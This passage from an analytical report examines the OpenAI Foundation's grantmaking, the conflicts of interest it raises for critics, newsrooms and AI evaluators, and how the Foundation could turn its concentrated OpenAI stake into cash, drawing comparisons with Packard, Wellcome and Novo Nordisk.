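Every named donor gets some credit for a gift, so a better reputation is clearly an incidental benefit. It becomes a problem if the Foundation chooses worse grants because they look better. One test is whether the directors would still approve a grant if they had to make it anonymously. The hepatitis C program would easily pass, but it is less clear whether the decision to spread 163 grants over 35 states would.

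It would be more serious if the grants bought critics' silence. PICO California received $450,000 even though it belongs to the Eyes on OpenAI coalition. Its director told the Chronicle that the grant came with no limits on advocacy beyond those that apply to any charity, and that PICO would stay in the coalition. This is good evidence against a crude attempt to buy off critics. It is weak evidence about whether other groups stayed out of the coalition while they had applications pending, which they might do without the funder asking.

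Grants to newsrooms raise the same worry, because newsrooms report on AI companies. Local journalism was one of three subjects in the October 2026 People-First round. The OpenAI Foundation's recipients include Honolulu Civil Beat, which uses AI to make legislative records easier to search, and the Colorado News Collaborative, which connects 200 news organizations and is setting up an AI learning network for the state. Local outlets cover data centers, school contracts and state bills on AI, though few investigate OpenAI itself.

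Another recipient, the American Journalism Project, was already a partner of the nonprofit in 2023, according to OpenAI's tax return for that year. The return lists no grant to the project, so any money it received then probably came from the company. The project passes money on to local newsrooms, which separates them somewhat from the Foundation but also means one OpenAI partner can affect many outlets at once.

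Research on advertising suggests that the worry is real. A 2021 study by Graham Beattie and colleagues found that US newspapers wrote less about car recalls by manufacturers that had regularly advertised with them. The effect was larger for more serious recalls. An advertiser can leave next month, though, while a newsroom with a one-year unrestricted grant already has the money. Newsrooms can also disclose the grant in every story about AI, and readers should expect them to.

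### Useful data

The Foundation's $125 million for open health data could help the company improve GPT-Rosalind, the life sciences model it sells. UNC's measurements of hundreds of tumors, for example, may be useful for training it. But Google, Anthropic and graduate students will be able to use the same files, so the private benefit to the company looks incidental. The biggest companies will gain the most because they have the most computing power. The benefit would be more than incidental if the company saw the data early or helped choose what researchers measured, but there is no evidence of either.

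### Softer regulation

Of the known grants, the one to Common Sense Media is the hardest to judge. The group tests AI products and also campaigns for laws to protect children online. In January 2026, it and the company dropped their competing California ballot proposals on AI and children and backed a joint one. Four months later, Common Sense Media launched its Youth AI Safety Institute with money from the Foundation, Anthropic and others.

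The order of events doesn't show that the grant was a reward, and that is less likely because a competitor also gave money. Common Sense Media also rated ChatGPT-5 "high risk", which the company must have disliked. But the company was negotiating over legislation with an organization that its parent charity would soon fund. The Foundation could have reduced suspicion by giving through a pooled fund whose managers chose the evaluators, or by publishing the grant amount and the names of the directors who approved it.

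Zaremba's plan to pay for independent testing of AI models will create more cases like this. METR has generally refused payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it accepts free access to their models. If evaluators treat the Foundation's money as the company's, the most independent of them may refuse it, leaving the Foundation to fund those less concerned about independence.

The $250 million economic program faces a similar difficulty, because findings about job losses affect how governments tax and regulate AI. WIRED reported in December 2025 that the economist Tom Cunningham had left the company's research team, believing that it was becoming an advocacy operation. The company disputed this. Economists outside the company would be freer to publish unfavorable findings, so the Foundation has good reason to fund them. But it should promise not to see results before publication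 and let someone else choose the recipients.

### When the company gives

The $1 billion that the company announced for cyberdefense in September 2026 is easy to confuse with the $1 billion that the Foundation said in March it would invest across its programs. Neither the company's cyberdefense commitment nor the others in this table appear to use the Foundation's money.

| Program | Who pays | What recipients get |
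|---|---|---|
| Daybreak for Frontline Defenders, September 2026 | The company | Subsidized security tools, training and technical support, valued at $1 billion |
| Rosalind Biodefense | The company | Free use of GPT-Rosalind; no total announced |
| Grants to 14 organizations, August 2026 | The company | $1 million in cash altogether, plus up to $1 million in credits each |
| AI for Philanthropy workshop, September 2026 | Probably the company, with GitLab Foundation as co-host | A three-hour course |

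OpenAI's $1 billion pays for "subsidised access" to its own products, according to the Reuters report *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) in The Straits Times, so it is not a cash donation. If a water utility pays $20,000 for tools with a list price of $100,000, the company could count the $80,000 discount toward its billion, although providing the tools may cost it far less. It would also gain $20,000 and a customer. The utility may still be much safer, and small utilities badly need the help. But the Foundation has its own plan to protect organizations that can't afford security, and cash would let them hire a technician or buy a competitor's product.

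Rosalind Biodefense gives researchers and public health teams free access to the life sciences model for defensive work such as disease surveillance and vaccine development, according to OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program*. The company also expects to learn from the program. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* explains that partners will produce evidence about how AI can strengthen defenses and will inform safeguards and evaluations. The public gains if this makes the model safer. The program is also product testing by skilled users, which a company can do openly but a charity should be more careful about.

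The August grants went to 14 organizations chosen from more than 400 applicants. Under the terms reported in Scientific American's *OpenAI funds research to try to stop AI from being used*, the cash averages about $71,000 per recipient, while the credits for OpenAI's models could total $14 million, or an average of $1 million each. A group that wants the full value of its award therefore has to build its work around those models. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, which received a grant for its work on sharing warnings about biological threats, plans to spend its credits on tagging information.

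The workshop was much smaller but possibly more influential. OpenAI Academy's *AI for Philanthropy* (2026) advertised a session in Washington where foundation leaders would practice using ChatGPT Work for tasks such as reviewing proposals. It also promised to help them make better decisions about funding nonprofits that use AI. Foundations need this training, but it would be better coming from someone who doesn't sell AI products, because a funder who learns from OpenAI how to judge AI projects may adopt the company's view of what makes a good one.

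Companies may give in ways that help themselves, and a discount that protects a water supply is a legitimate example. The Foundation has to meet a stricter standard because it holds charitable assets. If the public confuses the Foundation with the company, it may credit the Foundation with gifts it didn't make and the company with independence it doesn't have. The Chronicle reports that some observers called a $2 million company program for research on AI's harms "grantwashing" because they feared it would give researchers conflicts of interest and leave the largest risks unaddressed. That criticism is about the company's giving and wouldn't apply to an Alzheimer's grant.

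### Do funders shape findings?

The best evidence comes from medicine. A 2017 Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues combined 75 papers that compared industry-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The industry-funded studies were 27 percent more likely to report that the product worked and 34 percent more likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion. So if 50 of every 100 other studies found that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 industry-funded ones would.

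The usual signs of sloppy research didn't explain this gap. If anything, the industry-funded trials were better at hiding from patients and doctors who was getting which treatment. Sponsors can get the answer they want from a careful trial by choosing a weak competitor or the wrong dose, or by not publishing a disappointing result. In 2006 Stephan Heres and colleagues examined 33 company-funded trials that compared newer antipsychotics with one another. Nine out of ten favored the sponsor's drug. Some found olanzapine better than risperidone, others risperidone better than quetiapine, and others quetiapine better than olanzapine.

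Companies might also fund trials mainly when they already expect their drug to do well. The economist Tamar Oostrom accounted for this in a 2024 study by comparing trials of the same psychiatric drugs with different sponsors. A drug looked 36 percent more effective when its manufacturer paid for the trial. The gap shrank as researchers began routinely registering their plans in public before starting, which suggests that unpublished results caused much of it.

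Studies of technology funding mostly measure how common researchers' ties to industry are. Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla reported in 2021 that, among computer scientists at four leading universities whose funding they could trace, more than half had taken money from large technology companies. Joseph Bak-Coleman and colleagues reported in 2026 that half of the social media research in top journals had industry ties that its authors could have disclosed but mostly didn't. Research with such ties focused less on the effects of the platforms' design. This correlation may arise because researchers who are interested in other questions get along better with companies.

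Meta's work with outside academics on the 2020 US election is a more detailed example. The academics controlled the final text of their papers and registered their plans in advance, and Meta didn't pay them. Michael Wagner, whom the project appointed as an independent observer, found the research rigorous but called the arrangement "independence by permission", because Meta staff knew the data and influenced which questions the team could ask. Evaluators of AI models depend on developers in the same way, whoever pays them.

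Research on company-linked foundations is closer to the OpenAI Foundation's case. Marianne Bertrand and colleagues found in 2020 that these foundations gave more to charities in a congressional district after its representative joined a committee that mattered to the company. They estimated that politics motivated about 6 percent of the giving. In a second study, nonprofits became more likely to comment on a proposed federal rule soon after receiving money from a company that had commented on it. Their comments were also more similar to the company's than other nonprofits' comments were.

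The drug results apply poorly to most of what the Foundation funds. A drug company often designs the trial, owns the data and sells the product under study. Some of the Foundation's grantees, such as an orchestra in Pittsburgh, don't produce research findings at all. An Alzheimer's laboratory does, but OpenAI doesn't sell the drug being studied. The comparison is much stronger for tests of OpenAI's models, research on chatbots and children, and studies of AI's effect on jobs. I would be surprised if funding had no effect on findings in those areas, but nobody has measured it, and the 27 percent figure is not an estimate for AI.

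Bertrand's work also gives reason for caution about the community grants. Most giving in her study had no detectable political motive, which fits the Foundation's grants to food banks and dance companies. But lawmakers who hear from a local charity about an AI bill should still know whether it has received money from OpenAI's parent.

### The Foundation's defenses

The Foundation defends the People-First grants mainly by pointing to their product neutrality, which is a convincing answer to concerns about sales. If the 2026 recipients spent 5 percent of their $50 million on AI tools and half of that went to OpenAI, the company would receive $1.25 million, or 2.5 cents for every dollar granted. But a policy that treats all suppliers equally still helps the largest one when it enlarges the market. Neutrality also matters less for grants to evaluators and economists, because their conclusions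 could affect the company more than their software purchases would.

Unrestricted grants are the best protection the Foundation offers for its grantees' independence. A group that can spend its grant on rent has less reason to please the funder than one that must report on an AI project, and PICO's continued criticism is consistent with this. The protection weakens when a group hopes for another grant. Researchers who need money every year would be better protected by a multi-year grant that the Foundation couldn't withdraw because of their findings.

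The OpenAI Foundation also points out that it is a separate nonprofit corporation. Its directors therefore can't treat its assets as the company's and must answer to the attorneys general. But the two organizations still share people, and under an agreement with California, the company supplies the Foundation with staff and technology for free.

The Foundation could let Kolter, Christiano and some outside members decide on the few grants where separation from the company matters most, which are those for model evaluators, newsrooms and research on AI's harms. The full board would decide the rest. Kolter and Christiano have their own links to OpenAI, but no vote at the company. The Foundation already published a note about recusal when it appointed Christiano, listing which matters he would avoid in his government job. It could publish a similar one-sentence note with each large grant.

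## Giving from a stake in one private company

The Foundation's 2025 tax return, which The New York Times reported in early December 2026, lists $140.2 billion in company shares and $26.8 billion in rights to receive more shares. EconoTimes puts the year's grants at about $41 million. Grantees need cash to pay their staff, so before the Foundation can give much, someone has to buy its shares, lend against them or provide cash in some other way.

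### What the $167 billion measures

OpenAI's shares don't trade on an exchange, so accountants have to estimate what a willing buyer would have paid for them on December 31, 2025. They usually start from the price in a recent funding round or share sale and adjust it for what has happened since. If the Foundation still held 26 percent on that date, the $140.2 billion value of its stake implies that the whole company was worth about $539 billion, 8 percent more than at the recapitalization.

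That estimate soon looked low. In February 2026 new investors agreed to value the company at $730 billion, excluding the money they were investing, according to OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026).

In many private companies, new investors get preferred shares, which pay out before ordinary shares if the business fails, so the price of a new share overstates the value of an ordinary one. OpenAI says all its shareholders own the same type of stock, which makes the funding price a better guide to what the Foundation's shares are worth. But each funding round sells only a small part of the company to the investors who want it most, and the Foundation could get a much lower price per share if it tried to sell its whole stake at once. The shares and share rights account for the whole $167 billion, so that total includes nothing for the Foundation's power to appoint the company's board.

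The share rights are a warrant, a contract that lets the Foundation receive more shares in the future on set terms. The warrant expires 15 years after the recapitalization, around October 2040. The Foundation receives shares only if the share price has risen more than tenfold by then, and the number of shares increases with the price.

Suppose a warrant covers 100 shares at a set price of $10. If the shares end at $9, the holder gets nothing. At $15, the holder gains $5 on each share, or $500 in all. A company might pay that as 33 shares worth $15 each. At $20, the gain is $1,000, or 50 shares. OpenAI hasn't published the exact formula or the number of shares its warrant covers.

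A tenfold rise in 15 years requires growth of about 16.6 percent a year. The share price has roughly doubled since the recapitalization, so it still has to rise about fivefold in 14 years, or 12 percent a year. The company would then be worth at least $5 trillion, and more if it had issued new shares in the meantime.

The warrant's value depends a lot on how much the accountants expect the share price to swing. Suppose the exercise price is ten times the starting share price, the warrant runs for 15 years and the interest rate is 4 percent. The standard option formula then gives about 21 cents for every dollar of shares covered if the price typically moves by 40 percent a year, and 51 cents if it moves by 60 percent. The $26.8 billion figure is therefore much less certain than the $140.2 billion one, and the warrant is unlikely to pay for any grants before 2040.

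### A smaller share of a larger company

When a company sells new shares, its existing shareholders own a smaller percentage of it, which is called dilution. Dilution doesn't make them poorer if the new investors pay a fair price, because the company now has the investors' cash.

| Date | Company's value | Foundation's share | Value of its shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 28, 2025 | $500 billion | 26 percent | $130 billion |
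| December 31, 2025 | About $539 billion | 26 percent, if unchanged | $140.2 billion |
| February 27, 2026 | $840 billion with the new money | At least 21 percent | Over $180 billion |
| November 6, 2026 | $1.25 trillion | 21 to 22 percent (estimate) | $260 billion to $275 billion (estimate) |

The February round grew to $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the Foundation's percentage since then. If the new investors alone had diluted the Foundation's stake, it would have owned about 22 percent at the end of the round. OpenAI's figure of "over $180 billion" for the stake allows for a slightly lower percentage, perhaps because the company had also issued shares to staff.

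Deutscher's *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026) reports that the November round could reach $20 billion. That is only 1.6 percent of the company's value, so it should barely change the Foundation's share. UNN's *OpenAI пропонує передати адміністрації Трампа 5% акцій* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported in July that OpenAI had offered 5 percent of its shares to the US government, which could dilute the Foundation more. If the company issued those shares for nothing, the Foundation would lose about $13 billion at the November price, because no cash would come in to offset the dilution.

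### How unlisted shares become grants

The simplest way for the Foundation to raise cash from its stake is to sell some shares privately to another investor. *Thrive Capital's first investor letter* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Thrive, a large OpenAI investor, was selling part of its stake in August 2026. Private companies usually reserve the right to approve such sales, but that should be a small obstacle for the Foundation, which appoints OpenAI's whole board. California's agreement with OpenAI also doesn't require notice of ordinary share sales.

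Finding buyers may be a larger obstacle. Deutscher reports that the company has committed more than $665 billion to chips and data centers, and it needs money from many of the investors who might buy the Foundation's shares. A large sale could compete with the company's fundraising, and buyers might wonder why the owner that knows the company best wants to sell. US law also forbids selling shares on the basis of important information the buyer doesn't have. Most of the Foundation's directors sit on the company's board and learn such information there, so the Foundation would have to disclose it or wait.

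In a tender offer, a buyer invites a group of shareholders to sell at a fixed price. CTech's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain* describes an August 2026 offer in which OpenAI itself bought about $7 billion of shares from current and former employees. OpenAI could make the Foundation a similar offer, but the directors who sit on both boards would then be on both sides of the deal, and the company would have less cash for its data centers.

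The Foundation could also borrow, as the Ford Foundation did in 2020 when it sold $1 billion of long-term bonds so that it could give more during the pandemic without selling investments at a bad time. Ford could repay from a broad portfolio, but a lender to the OpenAI Foundation would probably want shares as security. If the Foundation borrowed $5 billion against $25 billion of shares at 7 percent, it would owe $350 million a year in interest, a large sum compared with its present grants. If the share price then fell by 60 percent, the loan would equal half the value of the shares securing it, and the lender might demand repayment when the shares were hardest to sell.

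Dividends are an inefficient way to fund the Foundation. With a 21 percent stake, it would receive $1 billion only if the company paid nearly $4.8 billion to all its shareholders. A company that keeps raising money from investors also has little reason to pay dividends.

The Foundation could instead give away the shares themselves. Warren Buffett has supported the Gates Foundation this way since 2006, but his company, Berkshire Hathaway, is publicly traded, so the Gates Foundation can sell the shares whenever it needs cash. A small clinic with OpenAI shares might wait years for a buyer, and the shares might lose half their value in the meantime. This method would work better for a large university, or for a new grantmaking charity with its own investment staff.

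### What a listing would change

A public listing would make it much easier for the foundation to sell shares. In June 2026 the company filed confidentially to go public, according to Inside Philanthropy, which called it unusual for a charity to steer a company through a listing. But a charity has sold shares in a large listing before. When Ford Motor went public in 1956, the Ford Foundation sold all the shares on offer, for more than $600 million.

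*Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) reported in September that Altman had ruled out a 2026 listing partly because of the work needed on safety and alignment. Deutscher reports that the company now plans to list in 2027. Large shareholders usually agree not to sell for about six months after a listing, so the Foundation might have to wait until late 2027 or 2028 to sell on the exchange, unless it sold shares in the offering itself.

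After that, the rules would allow large sales. A shareholder with control of a US company can normally sell up to 1 percent of the company's shares every three months, or the average weekly trading volume if that is higher. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, 1 percent is $12.5 billion a quarter.

The Foundation therefore has a financial interest in an early listing. The company does too, because $35 billion of Amazon's investment depends on either a listing or a technological milestone. The directors have to weigh these interests against the safety reasons Altman gave for delay.

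### Where did the 2026 cash come from?

The nonprofit had $14 million in net assets at the end of 2024, according to OpenAI's tax return for that year. It granted $41 million in 2025, so it must have received at least $27 million, unless it still owed some of the grants at the end of the year. Eastmoney reports that it had paid out several hundred million dollars more by December 2026. The Foundation doesn't appear to have explained publicly how it raised the money.

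The company may have donated the $300 million, which would be about 0.25 percent of the $122 billion it had just raised. The Foundation may also have sold a few shares or borrowed against them. A $300 million sale would involve less than 0.04 percent of the company, so the Foundation could have arranged it privately without attracting much attention.

The source of the Foundation's money affects its independence. If the Foundation sells shares it holds in the company, it can decide how much to give. If it relies on the company's donations, it needs the company's agreement every year, as an ordinary corporate foundation does, although its directors could in theory use their power over the company's board to insist on the donations.

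The Foundation's tax return for 2026 should largely show where its money came from, because the form has separate lines for donations from related organizations, dividends, sales of securities and loans. The return may not appear until November 2027, but the Foundation could disclose this information now.

### How much it would have to sell

The 5 percent payout rule for private foundations doesn't apply to the OpenAI Foundation, but the percentage is a useful benchmark. The table applies it to the 2025 figures and then to share prices half and twice as high, assuming for simplicity that the share rights change in value at the same rate as the shares.

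| | Price halved | End of 2025 | Price doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's value | $270 billion | $539 billion | $1,078 billion |
| Foundation's assets | $83.5 billion | $167 billion | $334 billion |
| 5 percent payout | $4.2 billion | $8.35 billion | $16.7 billion |
| Part of the company sold for that payout | 1.5 percent | 1.5 percent | 1.5 percent |
| $1 billion as a share of assets | 1.2 percent | 0.6 percent | 0.3 percent |
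| Part of the company sold to raise $25 billion | 9.3 percent | 4.6 percent | 2.3 percent |

A payout set as a percentage of assets always requires selling the same fraction of the company, but the grant budget rises and falls with the share price. A fixed budget protects grantees from those swings, but the Foundation has to sell twice as many shares when the price halves. Many endowments compromise by basing each year's budget on their average asset value over about three years.

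A 5 percent payout looks feasible even before a listing. The $8.35 billion is slightly more than the company spent on employees' shares in August. At the November price, 5 percent of the Foundation's shares alone would be about $13 billion a year, or roughly 1 percent of the company.

Selling at this rate would reduce the Foundation's holding slowly. The share rights can't be sold like ordinary shares, so the Foundation would have to fund the whole payout by selling shares. At the 2025 valuation, it would sell about 6 percent of its shares each year and still have 54 percent of them after ten years. If the share price rose just over 6 percent a year, the remaining shares would stay worth as much as the original holding.

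Few of the Foundation's current programs depend on a high share price. If its assets fell by 80 percent from their 2025 level, it would still have $33 billion, and giving $1 billion a year would use 3 percent of that. The $25 billion pledge depends more on the price, because a fall of more than 82 percent would leave the Foundation's shares worth less than the pledge. The more immediate danger is that, for a time, nobody will buy the shares at a reasonable price, which could stop payments even if the price later recovered.

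### Hold or sell?

Taylor argues that as the company succeeds, its shares will pay for more philanthropy. So far he has been right. If the Foundation had sold $10 billion of shares at the August price, it would have missed a gain of about $4.4 billion by November. If the shares rose 15 percent a year for a decade, the same holding would pay for four times as many grants.

But past growth is a weak reason to hold. Buyers also know about OpenAI's prospects, so the price already includes them. By early November the company was worth about 25 times its annualized revenue of $50 billion. EconoTimes reports that revenue was still at that level at the end of November and that the quarter was running nearly 20 percent below internal projections.

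Most individual shares also do worse than the market as a whole. Hendrik Bessembinder of Arizona State University found in 2018 that about 4 percent of US companies accounted for all of the stock market's gains over Treasury bills since 1926. OpenAI may well belong in that small group, but a charity with nearly all its assets in one company depends on that being true.

Keeping control is an even weaker reason for the Foundation to hold all its shares, because its power to appoint the company's board comes from separate voting rights. It could sell half its shares and keep that power. There may be a practical limit, since other owners would probably resent a charity with 2 percent of the company choosing the board, but the Foundation owns far more than that.

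Selling shares would reduce the risk and let the Foundation spend on urgent problems sooner. The charity's budget would also depend less on the directors' decisions about the company. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported in January 2026 that the Eyes on OpenAI coalition planned to press the Foundation to diversify in case an AI bubble burst. As a public charity, the Foundation can sell shares at a profit without paying tax on the gain.

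However, the Foundation could lose its public charity status by diversifying, and with it most of its control over the company, because interest and dividends lower its score on the public support test. To reduce this risk, it could spend the cash quickly, choose investments that pay little income, or use part of the money to endow independent charities. It should settle this with the IRS before it sells a large amount of stock.

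### Packard, Wellcome and Novo Nordisk

The David and Lucile Packard Foundation shows what can happen when a foundation holds a concentrated stake too long. At the end of 1999 it had about $13 billion, nearly all of it in the computer company Hewlett-Packard and its spin-off Agilent. Technology shares then collapsed, and by the end of 2002 the foundation had less than $5 billion, with grants accounting for a small part of the fall. The foundation laid off staff and cut its giving to about $200 million a year, less than half the earlier level.

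The Packard Foundation's shares didn't give it control of Hewlett-Packard either. In 2001 it owned about 10 percent of the company and opposed its merger with Compaq, but the other shareholders narrowly approved the deal. The OpenAI Foundation has much stronger control over its company. Its current grants are also tiny compared with its assets, which would still be worth about $62 billion if they fell by 63 percent, as Packard's did. But as its long-term programs grow, such a fall would put its grantees at greater risk.

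The Wellcome Trust in Britain sold its drug company in stages. It owned the whole company until 1986, when it listed the business and sold about a quarter of it. In 1992 it raised more than £2 billion by cutting its holding to about 40 percent. It sold the rest in 1995, when Glaxo took over the company for £9 billion. By 2024 the trust had a broad portfolio worth about £37 billion and was spending about £1.6 billion a year on charitable work. This is good evidence that a charity can sell slowly and thrive, but Wellcome gave up control of its company, which the OpenAI Foundation wouldn't have to do.

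The Novo Nordisk Foundation is closer to what OpenAI's directors seem to want. It holds about 28 percent of the shares in the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk but 77 percent of the votes, and in 2024 it awarded grants of about 10 billion kroner, or roughly $1.4 billion. The shares then lost more than half their value between mid-2024 and the end of 2025. The foundation didn't have to sell them at the low price, because it receives dividends from a profitable business and has a separate investment portfolio worth more than €20 billion.

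In November 2025 the Novo Nordisk Foundation also used its control of Novo Nordisk to replace much of the company's board, and the foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, became the company's chair too. The foundation and the company are therefore less separate than the Chronicle suggested when it contrasted Novo Nordisk's foundation with OpenAI's.

Holding one company's stock has sometimes worked very well. The Lilly Endowment kept most of its money in the drug company Eli Lilly and ended 2024 with nearly $80 billion, more than three times what it had four years earlier. But people remember Lilly partly because its stock rose, and the Packard Foundation's directors also had good reason to admire their company in 1999.

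Novo Nordisk is a good model for keeping control of a company and Wellcome for selling shares in one. The OpenAI Foundation could keep its voting rights and most of its shares while selling steadily, perhaps starting with enough to cover the next two or three years of grants. It doesn't need to guess when the price will peak. Raising the entire $25 billion would mean selling only about 2 percent of the company at the November price.

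### When the money moves with the danger

The Foundation uses shares in an AI company to fund work on AI's harms, so the money for that work depends on the industry's success. This can be useful. If AI replaced many workers and the company earned huge profits from it, the Foundation would have more money just as more people needed help. The economist Brigitte Roth Tran has argued that a charity can gain by investing in companies whose activities it opposes, because it will have the most to spend when those activities grow.

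That argument fails if OpenAI loses value while the harms from AI grow. A competitor could win the market and cause the same job losses while OpenAI's shares became nearly worthless. An accident with one of OpenAI's own models could also destroy the company's value and create an urgent need for the safety and security work that its shares were supposed to fund. A fund that owned many AI and chip companies would be better protected in the first case, though perhaps not in the second, because a serious accident could hurt the whole industry.

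Other safety donors may not be able to fill the gap. Stan calls independent scrutiny of AI "a derivative of frontier AI valuations", since the expected growth in philanthropy depends on OpenAI and Anthropic listing their shares. A crash could therefore reduce the assets of several of the field's main funders in the same month. Researchers who had sought money from more than one donor might find that all of their donors depended on AI valuations.

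The Foundation's own safety decisions can also reduce the value of its stake. If its directors delayed a powerful model for safety reasons and the company lost 5 percent of its value, the Foundation would lose about $13 billion at the November price, 13 times the grants it approved in its first eight months of large-scale giving. The safety committee is not allowed to consider profits when it decides whether to stop a release. But the full board chooses the company's directors and sets the charity's budget, and its members will know how much money the charity would lose if the company slowed down.

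They could answer that the mission comes before the endowment, and that a catastrophe would cost far more than a delay. Both points are true, and the second gives a long-term owner a financial reason to care about safety. The decision is hardest when the danger is uncertain but a delay is sure to lose money. If the Foundation had already sold three-quarters of its shares and invested the proceeds outside the AI industry, the same delay would cost it a little over $3 billion and would not affect those proceeds.

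The Foundation could protect its grantees sooner by paying multi-year grants in full at the start. If it gave a model evaluator $30 million upfront for three years, the evaluator could keep working through a crash in OpenAI's shares, and could publish a finding that helped cause one without risking the grant. The Foundation couldn't withhold later payments if the work was poor, so this would suit organizations with a long record better than new ones.
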